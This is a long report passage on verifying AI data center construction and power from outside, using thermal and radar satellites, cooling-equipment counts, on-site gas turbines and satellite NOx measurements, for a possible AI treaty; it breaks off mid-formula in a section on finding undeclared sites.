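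SatVu's thermal camera records the temperature of outer surfaces, from which an analyst can infer that something inside is producing heat. SatVu makes larger claims in its marketing. Payload's *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2* quotes a SatVu executive who says that high-resolution thermal images let an analyst see "what is happening underneath the structure". SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) says that heat often reveals the start of operations days or weeks before a public announcement, but it cites no data center where anyone has checked this against the operator's records.

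HotSat-2, the replacement satellite, launched on March 30, 2026, and began commercial work in June, according to SatNews' *SatVu Initiates Commercial Operations for HotSat-2 Thermal Satellite* (2026). Its first published images, in SatVu's *First light, real insight* (2026), were of two oil refineries and a gas plant. One showed a Cuban refinery operating two days before the government announced its first products from domestic crude. That is encouraging because the question at a data center would be similar. But no HotSat-2 result for a data center seems to have appeared yet, and a refinery burns fuel at temperatures far above those of a chiller.

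In a thermal image with 3.5-meter resolution, a chiller the size of a shipping container fills only two or three pixels, so a monitor could see that a row of chillers was warm but would struggle to tell which ones were running. Thick cloud blocks thermal infrared as well as visible light, although SatVu promises monitoring "regardless of weather".

HotSat-2 may also be unable to measure exact temperatures. It works in the mid-wave infrared, and *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) explains that measuring sea surface temperature requires two longer-wave channels to correct for water vapor in the air. HotSat-2 is therefore probably better at comparing one roof with the next than at measuring either one precisely. The World Meteorological Organization's *Satellite* record lists it as crossing the equator at local noon, so it also passes over the night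 side around midnight. Images taken then may help, because they would be free of the sun's effect on roofs.

Exhaust is another sign of activity at a site that burns gas for its own power. *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (2026) used a NASA satellite instrument to detect exhaust from the plant that powers Colossus 2.

### Radar through cloud and darkness

Weeks of cloud could prevent optical satellites from getting a single good image while builders clear land and raise a frame. Colossus 2 took less than eight months from clearing to first operation, and on a project that fast, such a gap would use up much of the warning time. Synthetic aperture radar can fill most of the gap. The satellite sends out its own radio pulses, so it works at night and through nearly all cloud, and it combines echoes from many points along its path to produce a sharper image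 than its small antenna could from one position.

Commercial radar satellites now produce images about as sharp as commercial satellite photographs. The Finnish company ICEYE offers detail down to 25 centimeters, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *ICEYE launches six SAR satellites for sovereign intelligence and Earth observation missions*, and had launched 70 satellites by the spring of 2026. In November, Jewett (2026) reported in *Iceye's Fifth Generation SAR Satellite Built for 11cm Resolution* that the company's next model should reach 11 centimeters.

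These figures come from manufacturers, but NASA has tested those of a competitor, the American company Umbra. *Principal Investigator and Quality Assessment Reports Evaluate Umbra Synthetic Aperture Radar Data* found that Umbra's images were as sharp as advertised but less accurately positioned than they should have been, and that their brightness readings were worse than those of well-calibrated radars. The position errors would matter little at a known site, because an analyst can align the images using the buildings in them. Unreliable brightness is more of a problem for software that flags changes automatically.

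Radar should be able to track earthworks, steel frames and new rows of equipment. This expectation is based on its performance at other construction sites, since FAS lists its use on data centers as needing further research. Radar images also lack color and take more training to read than photographs. Radar would work best as a supplement to photographs, for example to show that a frame went up in March when the next clear photograph is from May.

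### What remains hidden indoors

None of these sensors can identify or count the chips in a finished hall. Epoch publishes chip types for many sites, but where it has no direct information, it infers them from the chips the owner was buying about three months before the building opened. This works for companies whose purchases are fairly well known, but it would work badly for a government that bought chips through intermediaries or made its own.

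Images rarely show who uses a site, because AI developers rent halls from other companies and often keep the terms secret. Epoch AI lists Google as the owner of the chips in Omaha but marks the user, Google DeepMind, as "speculative", even though DeepMind is part of Google.

Thermal images are unlikely to help distinguish AI training from other work. The chillers and transformers that glowed in the Rockdale image served a bitcoin mine, and they could have looked much the same if the halls had held AI chips.

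Because of such gaps, the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that satellite images have limited value for tracking the spread of computing power. According to FAS, they said that the number of chips, their type and the power they consume are all hard to determine from an image. FAS agrees about the chips but says that images still provide an independent check on visible infrastructure, construction progress and, roughly, capacity.

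The two positions conflict less than they appear to. Heim and Pilz asked how much computing power exists and where it is, and their objection still stands for chips. FAS asked whether a building exists and how far along it is, which is close to what inspectors would need to know to verify a freeze on construction. Ajman is good evidence that satellite images can show this for a site whose purpose is known.

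The sources disagree more directly about power. Heim and Pilz wrote that images reveal little about it, but Epoch now estimates power for whole campuses from the number and size of their cooling units. FAS regards those estimates as approximations of what a site could use, because satellite images don't show how fast the fans are turning.

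## How accurately can a data center's power be estimated from outside?

A data center turns nearly all the electricity it uses into heat, and its cooling equipment usually stands outdoors, where a satellite can photograph it. In 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, the Epoch AI researcher Jean-Stanislas Denain calls cooling "a very useful clue for figuring out the power consumption". By Epoch's own figures, its estimates of IT power are usually within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. But Epoch could only test them at sites where it had another source to compare with, often a permit or a company statement, which a government with something to hide would not supply.

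### From fans to megawatts

Epoch AI works out a site's cooling capacity in four steps:

1. Identify the type of cooler. An air-cooled chiller blows outside air over coils, while a cooling tower cools water by letting some of it evaporate.
2. Count the units and the fans on each one.
3. Measure the diameter of the fans and the floor space each unit takes up.
4. Put these numbers into a regression, a formula that Epoch fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. The result is the amount of heat one unit can remove, in megawatts. Chillers and cooling towers have separate regressions.

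Two formulas then turn heat into electrical power:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of cooling units / cooling overhead

Facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead accounts for heat from sources other than the computers, such as power supplies and lights, which the coolers also have to remove. SemiAnalysis' *Datacenter Anatomy Part 2* gives a rule of thumb that cooling equipment uses 60 to 80 percent of a data center's non-IT electricity, while electrical losses, lighting and offices account for the rest. At a site with 100 MW of IT power and a PUE of 1.3, that remainder would be 6 to 12 MW. If all of it ended up as heat indoors, the coolers would have to remove 106 to 112 MW, a cooling overhead of about 1.1.

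The second formula depends on a PUE that an outside observer usually has to assume. With Epoch's two defaults, 1.2 and 1.4, the same 100 MW site would have a facility power of 120 or 140 MW. Epoch's evidence for these values includes an industry survey that found an average of 1.44 at data centers of 30 MW or more. SemiAnalysis points out that PUE can also be misleading because the fans inside servers generally count as IT equipment. A liquid-cooled server needs less fan power, so it can have a worse PUE than an air-cooled one that uses more electricity overall.

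### The cooling towers at Omaha

Epoch's best-documented check is at Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska. Epoch counted seven cooling towers beside one building. Each tower has two fans 5.5 meters across. The model gave a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, or about 15 MW per fan.

A permit document for the site lists the towers' nominal capacity as 144,480 gallons of water a minute. Engineers conventionally allow three gallons a minute for each "cooling tower ton", a unit equal to 4,396 watts of heat, so the listed capacity corresponds to 48,160 tons, or 211.7 MW. The estimate from the image was less than 1 percent below this.

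The estimate's closeness to the permit figure is impressive, but it is partly luck. In an image with 50-centimeter resolution, an analyst who misjudged a fan's width by one pixel would get the diameter wrong by about 9 percent and the area wrong by up to 19 percent. If capacity rises with fan area, the estimate could shift by a similar amount. The permit figure is also nominal. The conversion in effect assumes that the water cools by 10°F (5.6°C) in the tower, but the real drop depends on the weather and on how Google runs the equipment.

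The match also concerns cooling, whereas a treaty would more likely limit electricity. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* puts the IT power of each building at 79 MW, but the towers at one of them could remove 210.5 MW of heat. With a cooling overhead of 1.1, Epoch's formula would convert that to 191 MW of IT power, 2.4 times the published figure. The site summary doesn't explain the difference. Google may have installed spare towers, or the building may hold non-AI computing equipment that Epoch leaves out, but these are guesses.

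Three buildings are now running at Google's Omaha site. A foreign monitor working only from images, who found the same cooling towers at each building, could calculate about 570 MW of IT power, while Epoch lists the site at 237 MW. If the higher figure is wrong, the error would come from assuming that Google bought only as much cooling as its computers need, not from miscounting or mismeasuring the towers.

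### How large the errors are

Epoch publishes several error figures, and they measure different things.

The widest uncertainty comes from the cooling equipment. According to manufacturers' specifications, a cooler's real capacity can be between half and twice what the model predicts, depending on the operating point its owner chooses. Epoch used to attribute this range to fan speed, since a faster fan moves more air and removes more heat.

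In practice, Epoch AI has not seen errors that large. In the two cases where it obtained a true cooling capacity, it calls its estimates near-perfect. Where it had some other reference value, the model's predictions were between 77 and 118 percent of that value. Epoch's analysis also suggests that 80 percent of its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the actual value. This is slightly better than its earlier claim. PurePC's *Satelity zdemaskują ukryte fabryki AI* reported, when the database covered only 13 sites, that Epoch was 80 percent confident the true value was between 66 and 150 percent of its estimate.

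The table shows what each figure would mean for a site that Epoch estimated at 100 MW.

| Basis of the error figure | Range for the true value |
|---|---|
| Comparison with reference values | 85–130 MW |
| Current 80 percent range | 71–140 MW |
| Earlier 80 percent range | 66–150 MW |
| Equipment specifications | 50–200 MW |

The first row is the least reliable. Epoch acknowledges that the largest error was higher before it tuned the model, partly on the reference data, so the model may be less accurate for new sites. Some of the reference values are also estimates, such as IT power calculated from the number of chips. Epoch trusts that method more than the cooling model, but both could be wrong even when their results match.

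The 80 percent range is more useful, but it leaves out one site in five. Errors expressed as ratios are commonly assumed to follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. If these errors do, and 80 percent of estimates are within a factor of 1.4, then 95 percent would be within a factor of about 1.7, and roughly one in 120 would be wrong by more than a factor of two.

Having more chillers to count doesn't make the estimate more accurate. Most of the chillers at a site are likely to be the same model, so if the regression overstates the capacity of one by 20 percent, it overstates them all. Errors would partly cancel in a total for many sites with different equipment, so an observer might know a country's total capacity more accurately than that of any one building. But the errors wouldn't cancel if operators there all tended to buy more cooling than they needed.

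### When the equipment is misidentified

Mistakes in the first step can cause larger errors than any of these ranges. Epoch overestimated the power of a building at Fairwater, putting it at 1.5 GW, because it mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. A fan on a cooling tower can remove far more heat than a fan of the same size on a dry cooler, because evaporating a kilogram of water absorbs about as much heat as warming 240 kilograms of air by 10°C.

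Epoch recognized the Fairwater estimate as absurd because it knew roughly how much power a building of that size could use. This check becomes less reliable each year because new chips use more power in the same floor space. If a misidentification only doubled the estimate, analysts might think the building was just unusually power-dense.

The model gives no estimate for Amazon's standard data centers, which lack visible fans, so an observer needs another method, such as looking at the substation.

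### What other equipment can add

Epoch AI had six estimates of the power capacity of the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, some reported directly and others calculated from the cooling equipment or the chips. They ranged from 139 to 190 MW of facility power per building, a factor of 1.37, and Epoch settled on 147 MW as the most trustworthy figure. For all eight buildings the range is 1,112 to 1,520 MW, so all six estimates would put the completed campus above a gigawatt.

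The estimates for Colossus, SpaceXAI's first Memphis site, were less consistent. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) reports that Epoch's calculations ranged from about 200 to 500 MW, compared with a published capacity of 300 MW. FAS describes this as "in line" with the published figure, but a range that wide would also be in line with 210 MW or 490 MW. The FAS study isn't a fully independent test of the method, because its author had worked on Epoch's image analysis.

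FAS also tried estimating power from the substations at Colossus. In 2024 the local utility published an annotated satellite image that labeled a planned substation as 150 MW. A third substation of about the same size later appeared, so FAS inferred that it could also supply about 150 MW. This matched the utility's announcements that it was building a substation to supply another 150 MW. However, the first substation, which FAS had used for comparison, turned out to be supplying 142 MW.

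That is a small error, but the method only worked because the utility had published how much power one substation could supply. In a country where no utility publishes such figures, an analyst would have to compare the substation with ones elsewhere. Substations also give no information about electricity that a site generates itself.

Backup generators provide a third estimate. Operators often install enough to run the whole site, and in the United States an air-quality permit usually lists the number of generators and how much power each can produce. But Epoch warns that backup capacity is sometimes much lower than peak power, and that this is increasingly true of the largest AI data centers. In those cases, an estimate based on the generators would be too low.

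These methods are rough, but they can expose a large exaggeration. In January 2026, Elon Musk announced that Colossus 2 had reached a gigawatt. According to 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*, Epoch's researchers found only 350 MW of cooling capacity in a satellite image. Even if the true capacity were twice that, the site could have removed only 700 MW of heat.

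A treaty monitor would usually face the reverse problem, a government understating its capacity. Visible cooling is weaker evidence in that case. Too little cooling can show that a site is not running at a gigawatt, if none is hidden, but a large amount could be for spare capacity or future expansion.

### Without permits or company statements

In Epoch AI's *Five AI Data Centers Will Hit 1 GW in 2026* (2025), Ben Cottier, another researcher at the group, said it could estimate capacity "within surprisingly narrow margins" by combining satellite images with permit documents and hardware specifications. Epoch gives no separate error figure for sites where it has only images.

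The nearest thing to a test is in China. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates 170 MW of IT power in three working buildings at a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia. The Spanish technology site Xataka described the calculation in *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*. Epoch counted and measured the coolers on four buildings, one of them not yet operating, and arrived at 286 MW. Its two cross-checks gave 304 MW for the substation and 230 MW for the backup generators.

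The highest of those three numbers is 1.32 times the lowest, so they agree about as closely as the numbers for Abilene. But some of the Abilene sources reported the capacity directly, while all three Horinger numbers describe supporting equipment, and Huawei could have sized all of that equipment for more computers than it has installed.

Epoch seems to have assumed something like this. It cites a report that about 76 percent of the racks in the Horinger New Area, the district around the campus, are occupied, and it applies that rate to Huawei's buildings. Seventy-six percent of 286 MW is 217 MW, almost exactly the 216 MW that Epoch projects for the four buildings together. If that is how it reached its figure, the three working buildings would have about 224 MW of IT power with full racks, instead of 170 MW. The difference depends on one reported average for a whole district, which satellite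 images can't confirm.

Xataka is only partly right that Epoch relied on what is visible from the sky and not on official data. Besides the occupancy rate, Epoch used company disclosures and a local government's announcement that one building had passed a completion step. A state hiding a site would publish none of these. Epoch also left out one of the campus's three zones because its cooling didn't suggest AI work. That is reasonable for a database of AI data centers, but a cap on a whole site's power would have to include the zone.

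An estimate made without such documents would be a better test of remote observation, and Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* comes close. It estimates 221 MW of IT power at another campus in Inner Mongolia from satellite images, the cooling model and data about chips, and it lists no permits or company disclosures among its evidence for capacity. Nobody seems to have published a reliable figure to compare it with, so the estimate could be very accurate or wrong by half.

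Epoch AI's revisions suggest that power estimates depend less than compute estimates on information from inside the building. According to its *AI data centers updates*, on November 6, 2026 Epoch cut its compute estimate for Huawei's campus in Wuhu by 45 percent, from 97,000 to 53,000 H100 equivalents, after changing its view of which chips were there. Its power estimate for the same site fell by only 1 percent, from 199 to 197 MW. On the same day, it cut its power estimate for Horinger by 8 percent, from 184 to 170 MW. Small revisions don't prove that an estimate is accurate, however.

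Epoch could measure how much the documents contribute by having an analyst estimate the power of well-documented American sites from images alone, then comparing the estimates with the permits. It doesn't appear to have published such a test. Until someone does, it would be prudent to assume that the error for a site in a closed country is closer to a factor of 2 than a factor of 1.4, even when the cooling equipment is clearly visible and the analyst has identified it correctly.

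An intelligence agency might do better if it could identify a chiller's manufacturer and model. It could then look up the specifications, or buy the same model and measure it, instead of relying on the regression. It still wouldn't know how many of the chillers were spares.

### From capacity to electricity in use

All these methods estimate a site's capacity, the most power it could use. Average draw is typically 60 to 80 percent of capacity, according to Epoch AI, so estimates of draw are less certain than estimates of capacity. If a site's facility power is estimated at 130 MW and the estimate could be off by a factor of 1.4 either way, the true capacity is between 93 and 182 MW. Average draw could then be anywhere from 56 MW (60 percent of the lower figure) to 146 MW (80 percent of the higher one).

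A monitor wouldn't need to know how much power a data center is drawing to verify a limit on its capacity. Verifying an agreement to shut down or idle a site would require knowing this, and the monitor would first have to determine whether the site is running at all.

Ordinary satellite photographs sometimes show whether a data center's cooling equipment is running. Many satellite cameras record different colors a fraction of a second apart, so a spinning fan blade appears in a slightly different place in each color and leaves colored smears. Epoch AI's *Meta Eagle Mountain* treats such smears on many of the cooling fans, together with cars at the entrances, as strong evidence that two buildings are operating. At Horinger, Epoch saw smears on some of the fans of three buildings. In March 2026 it also saw condensed water vapor above the cooling towers of one building, but none above a neighboring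 building that still had a crane over it. These signs show that the coolers are running but not how hard, and a site could presumably run its fans while testing equipment or with half its racks empty.

Thermal images showed which equipment was active at the Rockdale bitcoin mine, and similar images could in principle narrow the range of power estimates for a data center. If half of a site's chillers were cold, it would probably be drawing much less power than its capacity. However, an operator can also run every chiller at half speed, in which case none would be cold.

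SatVu says that images from HotSat-2 can confirm "what is running, when, and at what intensity". As an example, it describes a refinery at Jamnagar, India, as running below full capacity when the satellite passed. Estimating a data center's power in megawatts from such images is harder. According to UP42's *SatVu*, a catalog entry from a company that sells satellite images, the HotSat-2 product records surface brightness temperature, which is how hot a surface appears from the infrared light it gives off.

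The heat a cooler removes depends on both how much it warms the air and how much air passes through it. Warming a cubic meter of air by one degree Celsius takes about 1.2 kilojoules, so a chiller that blows out 100 cubic meters of air a second, 10°C warmer than it went in, removes 1.2 MW of heat. At half the airflow and the same temperatures it removes 0.6 MW, but the two cases could look nearly identical in a thermal image. Heat removal by cooling towers is even harder to estimate, since much of the heat leaves as water vapor without making the tower itself very hot.

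An observer could avoid some of these problems by calibrating. Meter readings from a few cooperative sites with the same chillers could show what each level of power draw looks like on a cold night and on a hot afternoon, and the observer could then apply that to a foreign site. No study published in 2025 or 2026 seems to have tried this. UP42 shows a HotSat-2 image of a data center in Abilene, but only as a product sample, without a power estimate. FAS lists thermal imaging of data centers as a subject for future research and suggests examining the heat from roofs, walls, chillers and substations.

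Coarser thermal data are easy to misread. One study used NASA satellites to measure land temperatures around data centers from 2004 to 2024 and found an average rise of about 2°C when the centers began operating. The blogger Andy Masley argues that the warming attributed to data centers is not real. Even if he is wrong, a monitor would have reason to be careful with such data, because replacing a field with roofs and asphalt changes the ground temperature whether or not the buildings contain computers.

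Where a site burns gas for its own power, exhaust measurements like those in *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* might separately indicate how much electricity it is generating. For a site on the public grid, a foreign observer can currently tell with some confidence that the coolers are running, and can estimate the largest electrical load they could cool. No published study has yet measured from orbit how much of that maximum such a site is using.

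## What changes when a data center generates its own electricity?

The high-voltage lines and substation serving a data center on the public grid are evidence of its power supply. A very large site also shows up in the sales and demand figures that utilities publish. *Data centers’ electricity use is soaring* (Aldern, 2026) reports that the largest class of data centers takes 10 percent or more of the electricity sold in at least four American states. However, a government could stop publishing those figures.

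Behind-the-meter generation is electricity that a site makes for its own use. A data center that runs entirely on its own supply needs no transmission line, and its demand doesn't appear in regional figures. However, an observer can look for the site's power plant instead.

### How many sites plan to power themselves

In *Bypassing the Grid*, Thomas, who runs the power-project tracking firm Cleanview, counted 59 American data centers that planned to generate their own power as of mid-2026. Their planned generation totaled about 90 GW, more than a quarter of the country's planned data center capacity. The main motive is speed, since a grid connection in northern Virginia can take seven years.

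Most of this capacity may never be built. The planned total had passed 115 GW by November, but Newsroom America's *Data center developers plan more than 100 off-grid gas plants* (2026) cites Cleanview figures of 4.9 GW operating and 15.8 GW under construction, together 18 percent of that total.

The trend also looks mostly American. BloombergNEF, a research firm, tracked 181 GW of gas plants proposed beside data centers worldwide, including 165 GW in the United States, according to EconoTimes' *BNEF Tracks 181 GW of Proposed Gas-Fired Capacity Alongside Data Centers* (2026). Some of that imbalance could arise because American permits are public and many other countries' are not. Still, a Chinese monitor watching Texas would probably face this problem more often than an American monitor watching Inner Mongolia.

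### What each kind of supply looks like from above

Nearly all the plants now operating burn gas. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) says gas turbines can be recognized by cylindrical exhaust stacks that look like circles from above, square gray air filters beside them, and neat rows of units that all face the same way. The turbines are larger than backup generators.

Counting turbines is easier than determining their capacity, which varies by model. One manufacturer's turbines range from 16.5 to 38 MW each, by Thomas's figures, so an analyst who hasn't identified the model can only place the capacity of 27 turbines between 446 and 1,026 MW. Piston engines are smaller and more numerous. Meta's site in El Paso will use 813 generators of 450 kW each, about 366 MW in all.

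The pipeline that supplies a gas plant's fuel is also detectable. It is hidden once buried, but digging the trench disturbs a long strip of ground. The plant's hot exhaust should be easier to detect with thermal cameras than the mild warmth of a chiller.

Fuel cells turn gas into electricity through a chemical reaction, without burning it. Oracle and its partner plan to install up to 2.45 GW of them at Project Jupiter, a campus in New Mexico. The cells still need a pipeline and a lot of outdoor equipment, but Thomas says they emit about 92 percent less nitrogen oxide than turbines, which would leave little pollution for a satellite to measure.

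Solar panels are the easiest power source to see because they take up a lot of land. Suppose panels in a sunny place average 50 watts per square meter over day and night, and the gaps between rows double the land they need. Supplying 100 MW around the clock would then take 4 square kilometers, more than the entire Abilene campus. The site would also need batteries for the night, but an observer shouldn't add their power rating to the total, because batteries only store electricity generated by something else. The batteries planned for Meta's site in Bowling Green, Ohio, can deliver 339 MW, but only for two hours.

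Nuclear reactors would be very hard to miss during construction, and a typical one gives off about twice as much waste heat as electricity. But new reactors for data centers are years away. Meta has also agreed to buy power from existing nuclear plants, and a deal like that may cause no change visible to satellites, because the reactors were already running.

### Why installed generation doesn't show how much power a site uses

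Owners install spare units so that the computers keep running when a turbine fails. Nebius, which rents out computing power, has ordered 328 MW of fuel cells, of which only about 250 MW is guaranteed output. Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Have Announced More Than 100 GW* explains that its tracker lists total and guaranteed capacity separately. The tracker can give the guaranteed figure only where a developer or a permit discloses it.

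A turbine's role can also change without the turbine moving. At Abilene, the developer plans to run its turbines as the main supply until the grid connection is ready, then keep them as backup. Epoch AI expects almost every self-powered data center to join the grid eventually. An observer who saw the turbines and a substation at such a site could add their capacities and get twice the data center's actual power.

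Counting only the on-site turbines can also underestimate a campus's power. Ten turbines with a total capacity of 360 MW were operating at Abilene by mid-2026. Epoch later listed 824 MW of IT power for the campus, so the grid has to supply more than half.

It isn't always clear who a plant serves. A 4.5 GW gas project at Homer City, Pennsylvania, had no announced main customer when Thomas wrote. Khaleej Times' *AI's hunger for power sparks US private gas plant boom* (2026) reports that analysts connected a 7.5 GW plant in Texas to Amazon by combining air permits, construction permits and satellite images of land clearing, and that Amazon then confirmed the connection.

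Installed generation is most useful as an upper bound on a site's power use. A site with 200 MW of turbines and no other supply can't steadily use more than 200 MW. But the observer has to be confident that the site has no grid connection, which is hard to establish because cables can run underground.

### The turbines at Colossus

The best-known count of generators at a data center took place at the original Colossus, when SpaceXAI was still called xAI. The company began bringing in mobile gas generators in June 2024 and had its first chips running by early September.

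In January 2025, xAI applied for air permits for 15 turbines that it called permanent, according to DeSmog's *xAI Data Center Emits Plumes of Pollution, New Video Shows*. FAS instead reports that the company was offered permits for 15 temporary turbines in 2024.

That spring the Southern Environmental Law Center, a legal group opposed to the turbines, commissioned a flight over the site. The photographs showed 35 turbines. Thermal images showed heat coming from 33 of them, which was good evidence that they were running.

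The argument was about whether the turbines needed permits, and nobody seems to have disputed how many there were. FAS calls the extra turbines a clear violation, but Floodlight's *A different set of rules* reports that county officials maintained no permit was required, despite longstanding federal policy that one was. The county permitted 15 turbines in July 2025. FAS found 12 in a satellite image from October 19 and concluded that the company was complying.

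The 35 turbines were counted from a chartered airplane over open territory, which a foreign government couldn't have sent without permission. FAS argues that a purchased satellite image would have worked as well, and its own October count supports this for the number of turbines. The heat images would have been harder to replace, because SatVu had no working thermal satellite in spring 2025.

While the number of turbines at Colossus fell, SpaceXAI was adding turbines for Colossus 2 in Southaven, Mississippi, about 1.5 km from the data center. In *A new map reveals the true scale*, Jacobs reports that Epoch suggested the company may have chosen a site across the state line to get faster approval. Earthjustice counted at least 27 turbines there in a legal notice, with a capacity of 495 MW. By August 2026 there were 69, with a capacity of 1,771 MW.

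Scientific American reports that Mississippi let the turbines run without air permits on the condition that each left within 12 months. But the state later extended many of the deadlines into 2027, when the fleet will have been there for nearly two years. An AI treaty that exempted "temporary" generators could fail through similar extensions.

A count can also go out of date quickly. At Southaven, installed capacity grew from about 1.0 GW in April 2026 to 1.5 GW in May. The manufacturer of one common trailer-mounted turbine says it can be installed in 14 days, so a monitor would need new images at least every month.

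### Measuring exhaust from orbit

Satellites can also look for the turbines' emissions. The heat of combustion turns some of the nitrogen in air into nitrogen oxides (NOx). One of these, nitrogen dioxide, absorbs particular colors of sunlight, so an instrument in orbit can estimate how much is in the column of air that each pixel covers.

A University of Tennessee analysis for TIME magazine found that peak nitrogen dioxide near the original Colossus data center had risen by roughly 79 percent, Oil & Gas Watch reports. The researchers thought heavier use of a nearby power plant had contributed, so the result couldn't show how much of the increase came from the data center.

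Two studies in 2026 examined the Southaven fleet more carefully. Both used TEMPO, a NASA instrument that observes North America every daylight hour with pixels of 2 by 4.5 km. One pixel covers more than twice the area of the Abilene campus, so TEMPO can't distinguish individual turbines.

*Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* describes a search for a plume from a data center's turbines. The researchers discarded cloudy scenes and those with winds below 3 meters per second, rotated the rest so that the wind always blew in the same direction, and averaged them over two weeks. They then subtracted the pollution present before the turbines arrived. To check the method, they applied it to seven power plants with emission meters in their stacks. Its estimates were too low by an average factor of 1.78, so they corrected for that.

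A plume first appeared in December 2025, about four months after the first turbines arrived. Emissions averaged 870 ± 165 kg an hour after February 2026.

Qiang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center*, compared satellite measurements of nitrogen dioxide within 5 km of the turbines with those 10 to 20 km away. From April to July 2026, the difference grew by about half the site's previous normal level. The comparison works best in weak winds, which let the gas build up near its source. A second satellite instrument, TROPOMI, also showed a rise, which matters for a treaty because TROPOMI covers the whole world.

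Emissions from neighboring sources could have distorted the results of both studies, since another gas plant stands 1.5 km from the turbines. Qiang and colleagues calculated that this plant and a second one 14 km away would have had to emit about 75 times as much as they did to cause the increase. They could calculate this because both plants report hourly emissions to the US government. A monitor studying a closed country would have to estimate emissions from neighboring sources as well.

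Both studies found that the plant was running and that its output was growing, but Qiang and colleagues estimated its emissions at 216 kg an hour for April to July, a quarter of the other study's estimate. They calculated this from the turbine models and hours of use, and records of gas deliveries gave a similar result for late summer.

This disagreement makes it hard to estimate electricity output from exhaust. Qiang and colleagues estimate that turbines without catalytic controls emit 0.46 kg of NOx per megawatt-hour. At that rate, 870 kg an hour would require about 1,890 MW of output, twice the average capacity of such turbines on site during the period. The 216 kg figure would imply roughly 460 MW. The plume study calculates its own rate, 0.93 kg per megawatt-hour, by dividing emissions by installed capacity, so that rate can't show what fraction of the capacity was in use.

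Catalytic controls are a bigger obstacle. They use ammonia and a catalyst to turn NOx into nitrogen and water, and only 14 of the 69 turbines had them in late July. Qiang and colleagues estimate that they could detect about 100 kg of NOx an hour under the conditions at Southaven that spring. The table converts this into electrical output.

| Turbines | NOx per megawatt-hour | Smallest detectable output |
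|---|---|---|
| Southaven, without catalytic controls | 0.46 kg | about 220 MW |
| Southaven, with catalytic controls | 0.04 kg | about 2,500 MW |
| Abilene-type units with catalytic controls, from stack tests | 0.02 kg | about 5,000 MW |

A government could therefore hide a gigawatt-scale gas plant from this method by fitting ordinary pollution controls, which it would have good health reasons to do anyway. Southaven was unusually easy to detect. Its turbines produce more nitrogen oxides than any other facility in Tennessee, Mississippi or Arkansas, according to WPLN, a Nashville radio station.

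Carbon dioxide would be a better guide to how much gas a plant burns, because catalytic controls don't remove it and fuel cells that run on gas emit it too. But a plant's emissions are hard to detect because the air already contains so much carbon dioxide. A 1 GW plant with simple turbines emits roughly 500 tons an hour. If a wind of 3 meters per second carried this through a strip 2 km wide, carbon dioxide in the air column would rise by less than half a percent. For a 100 MW plant, the rise would be a tenth of that. No published study appears to have measured a data center's carbon dioxide from orbit.

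### Why a cap should cover power from every source

Restrictions on grid connections don't stop a company that can generate its own power. The utility AEP Ohio refused new data center agreements from March 2023 to July 2025. When Thomas wrote, Ohio led the country in behind-the-meter capacity under construction, partly because, in his view, the utility couldn't keep up with demand.

In August 2026, Texas paused grid connections but exempted sites that power themselves. The exemption was reasonable for protecting the grid, since a self-powered site puts no load on it, but a limit on AI with the same exemption would miss a lot of data center capacity. Developers were already planning 77 GW of gas plants in Texas to power data centers directly, according to Global Energy Monitor figures in Down To Earth's *US gas power proposals linked to data centres nearly doubled* (2026).

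A treaty should limit facility power, whatever the source and wherever the generators are. A company could get around a cap on grid supply by buying turbines, and around a cap on on-site generation by putting the turbines across the road, where they stand at Southaven. Estimates based on cooling equipment suit a limit on facility power because they don't depend on where the electricity comes from. A monitor could check those estimates against the turbines' capacity and ask, for example, why a site with 300 MW of generation and no visible grid connection had enough cooling for 600 MW.

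## Would an undeclared data center be found?

Comparing a site's turbines with its chillers works only if the monitor knows where the site is. A government that meant to break a limit on data centers might secretly build somewhere new instead of expanding a campus that its rivals already photograph. That would be an undeclared facility, which is one that an agreement covers but whose existence or purpose its owner has not disclosed.

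Searching a country for an undeclared data center is much harder than watching a known one. An analyst watching a known site compares this month's image with last month's, while an analyst searching a country has to look at every large building, most of them warehouses and factories, and decide which deserve a closer look. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), which knew the location when it studied Ajman, thinks that even very large data centers may look too generic to find in optical images without knowing where to look. FAS considers automatic detection mostly conceptual for now, since the software would need many training images and would still have to tell data centers from other industrial buildings.

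### What Epoch's database has missed

Epoch AI estimates that the sites it has located hold 46 percent (range 30 to 79 percent) of the compute from all AI chips sold. As of December 3, 2026, the compute it had not located was therefore about 1.2 times (range 0.3 to 2.3 times) the compute it had located. If the missing chips are as energy-efficient as those at known sites, they need about 18 GW of IT power (range 4 to 37 GW).

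Most of what Epoch's database omits is probably not secret. Epoch generally leaves out sites that opened before 2024, concentrates on the largest ones, and acknowledges that the many sites under 100 MW could add up to a significant amount. Coverage also depends on effort. Epoch estimated its coverage at only 15 percent in November 2025, when the database was new, according to 404 Media. That figure roughly tripled in the following year, though data centers did not become that much easier to see.

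An intelligence service could do worse than 46 percent in a closed country because many of Epoch's leads come from news reports, company announcements and social media, which might not be available there. For example, Epoch read that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, then searched images of the county for freshly cleared land. It recognized the buildings because they matched an Amazon site in Indiana. It came across Amazon and Microsoft sites in New Albany, Ohio, while looking for one of Meta's. Without an initial report, Epoch would have had no particular reason to examine either place.

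But an intelligence service could also do much better, because it has sharper satellites, intercepted communications and informants, and can concentrate on one rival instead of the whole world. A treaty monitor could therefore find a larger or smaller share of AI compute than Epoch did. Epoch's figure mainly shows that a small organization can locate a large share of the world's AI compute when most owners aren't hiding it.

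### How size and time affect the odds

Suppose that each time analysts review images of an area, they have a probability *p* of recognizing an undeclared data center there. If the reviews are independent, so that missing the site once doesn't make missing it again more likely, the chance of finding it within *n* reviews is:

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

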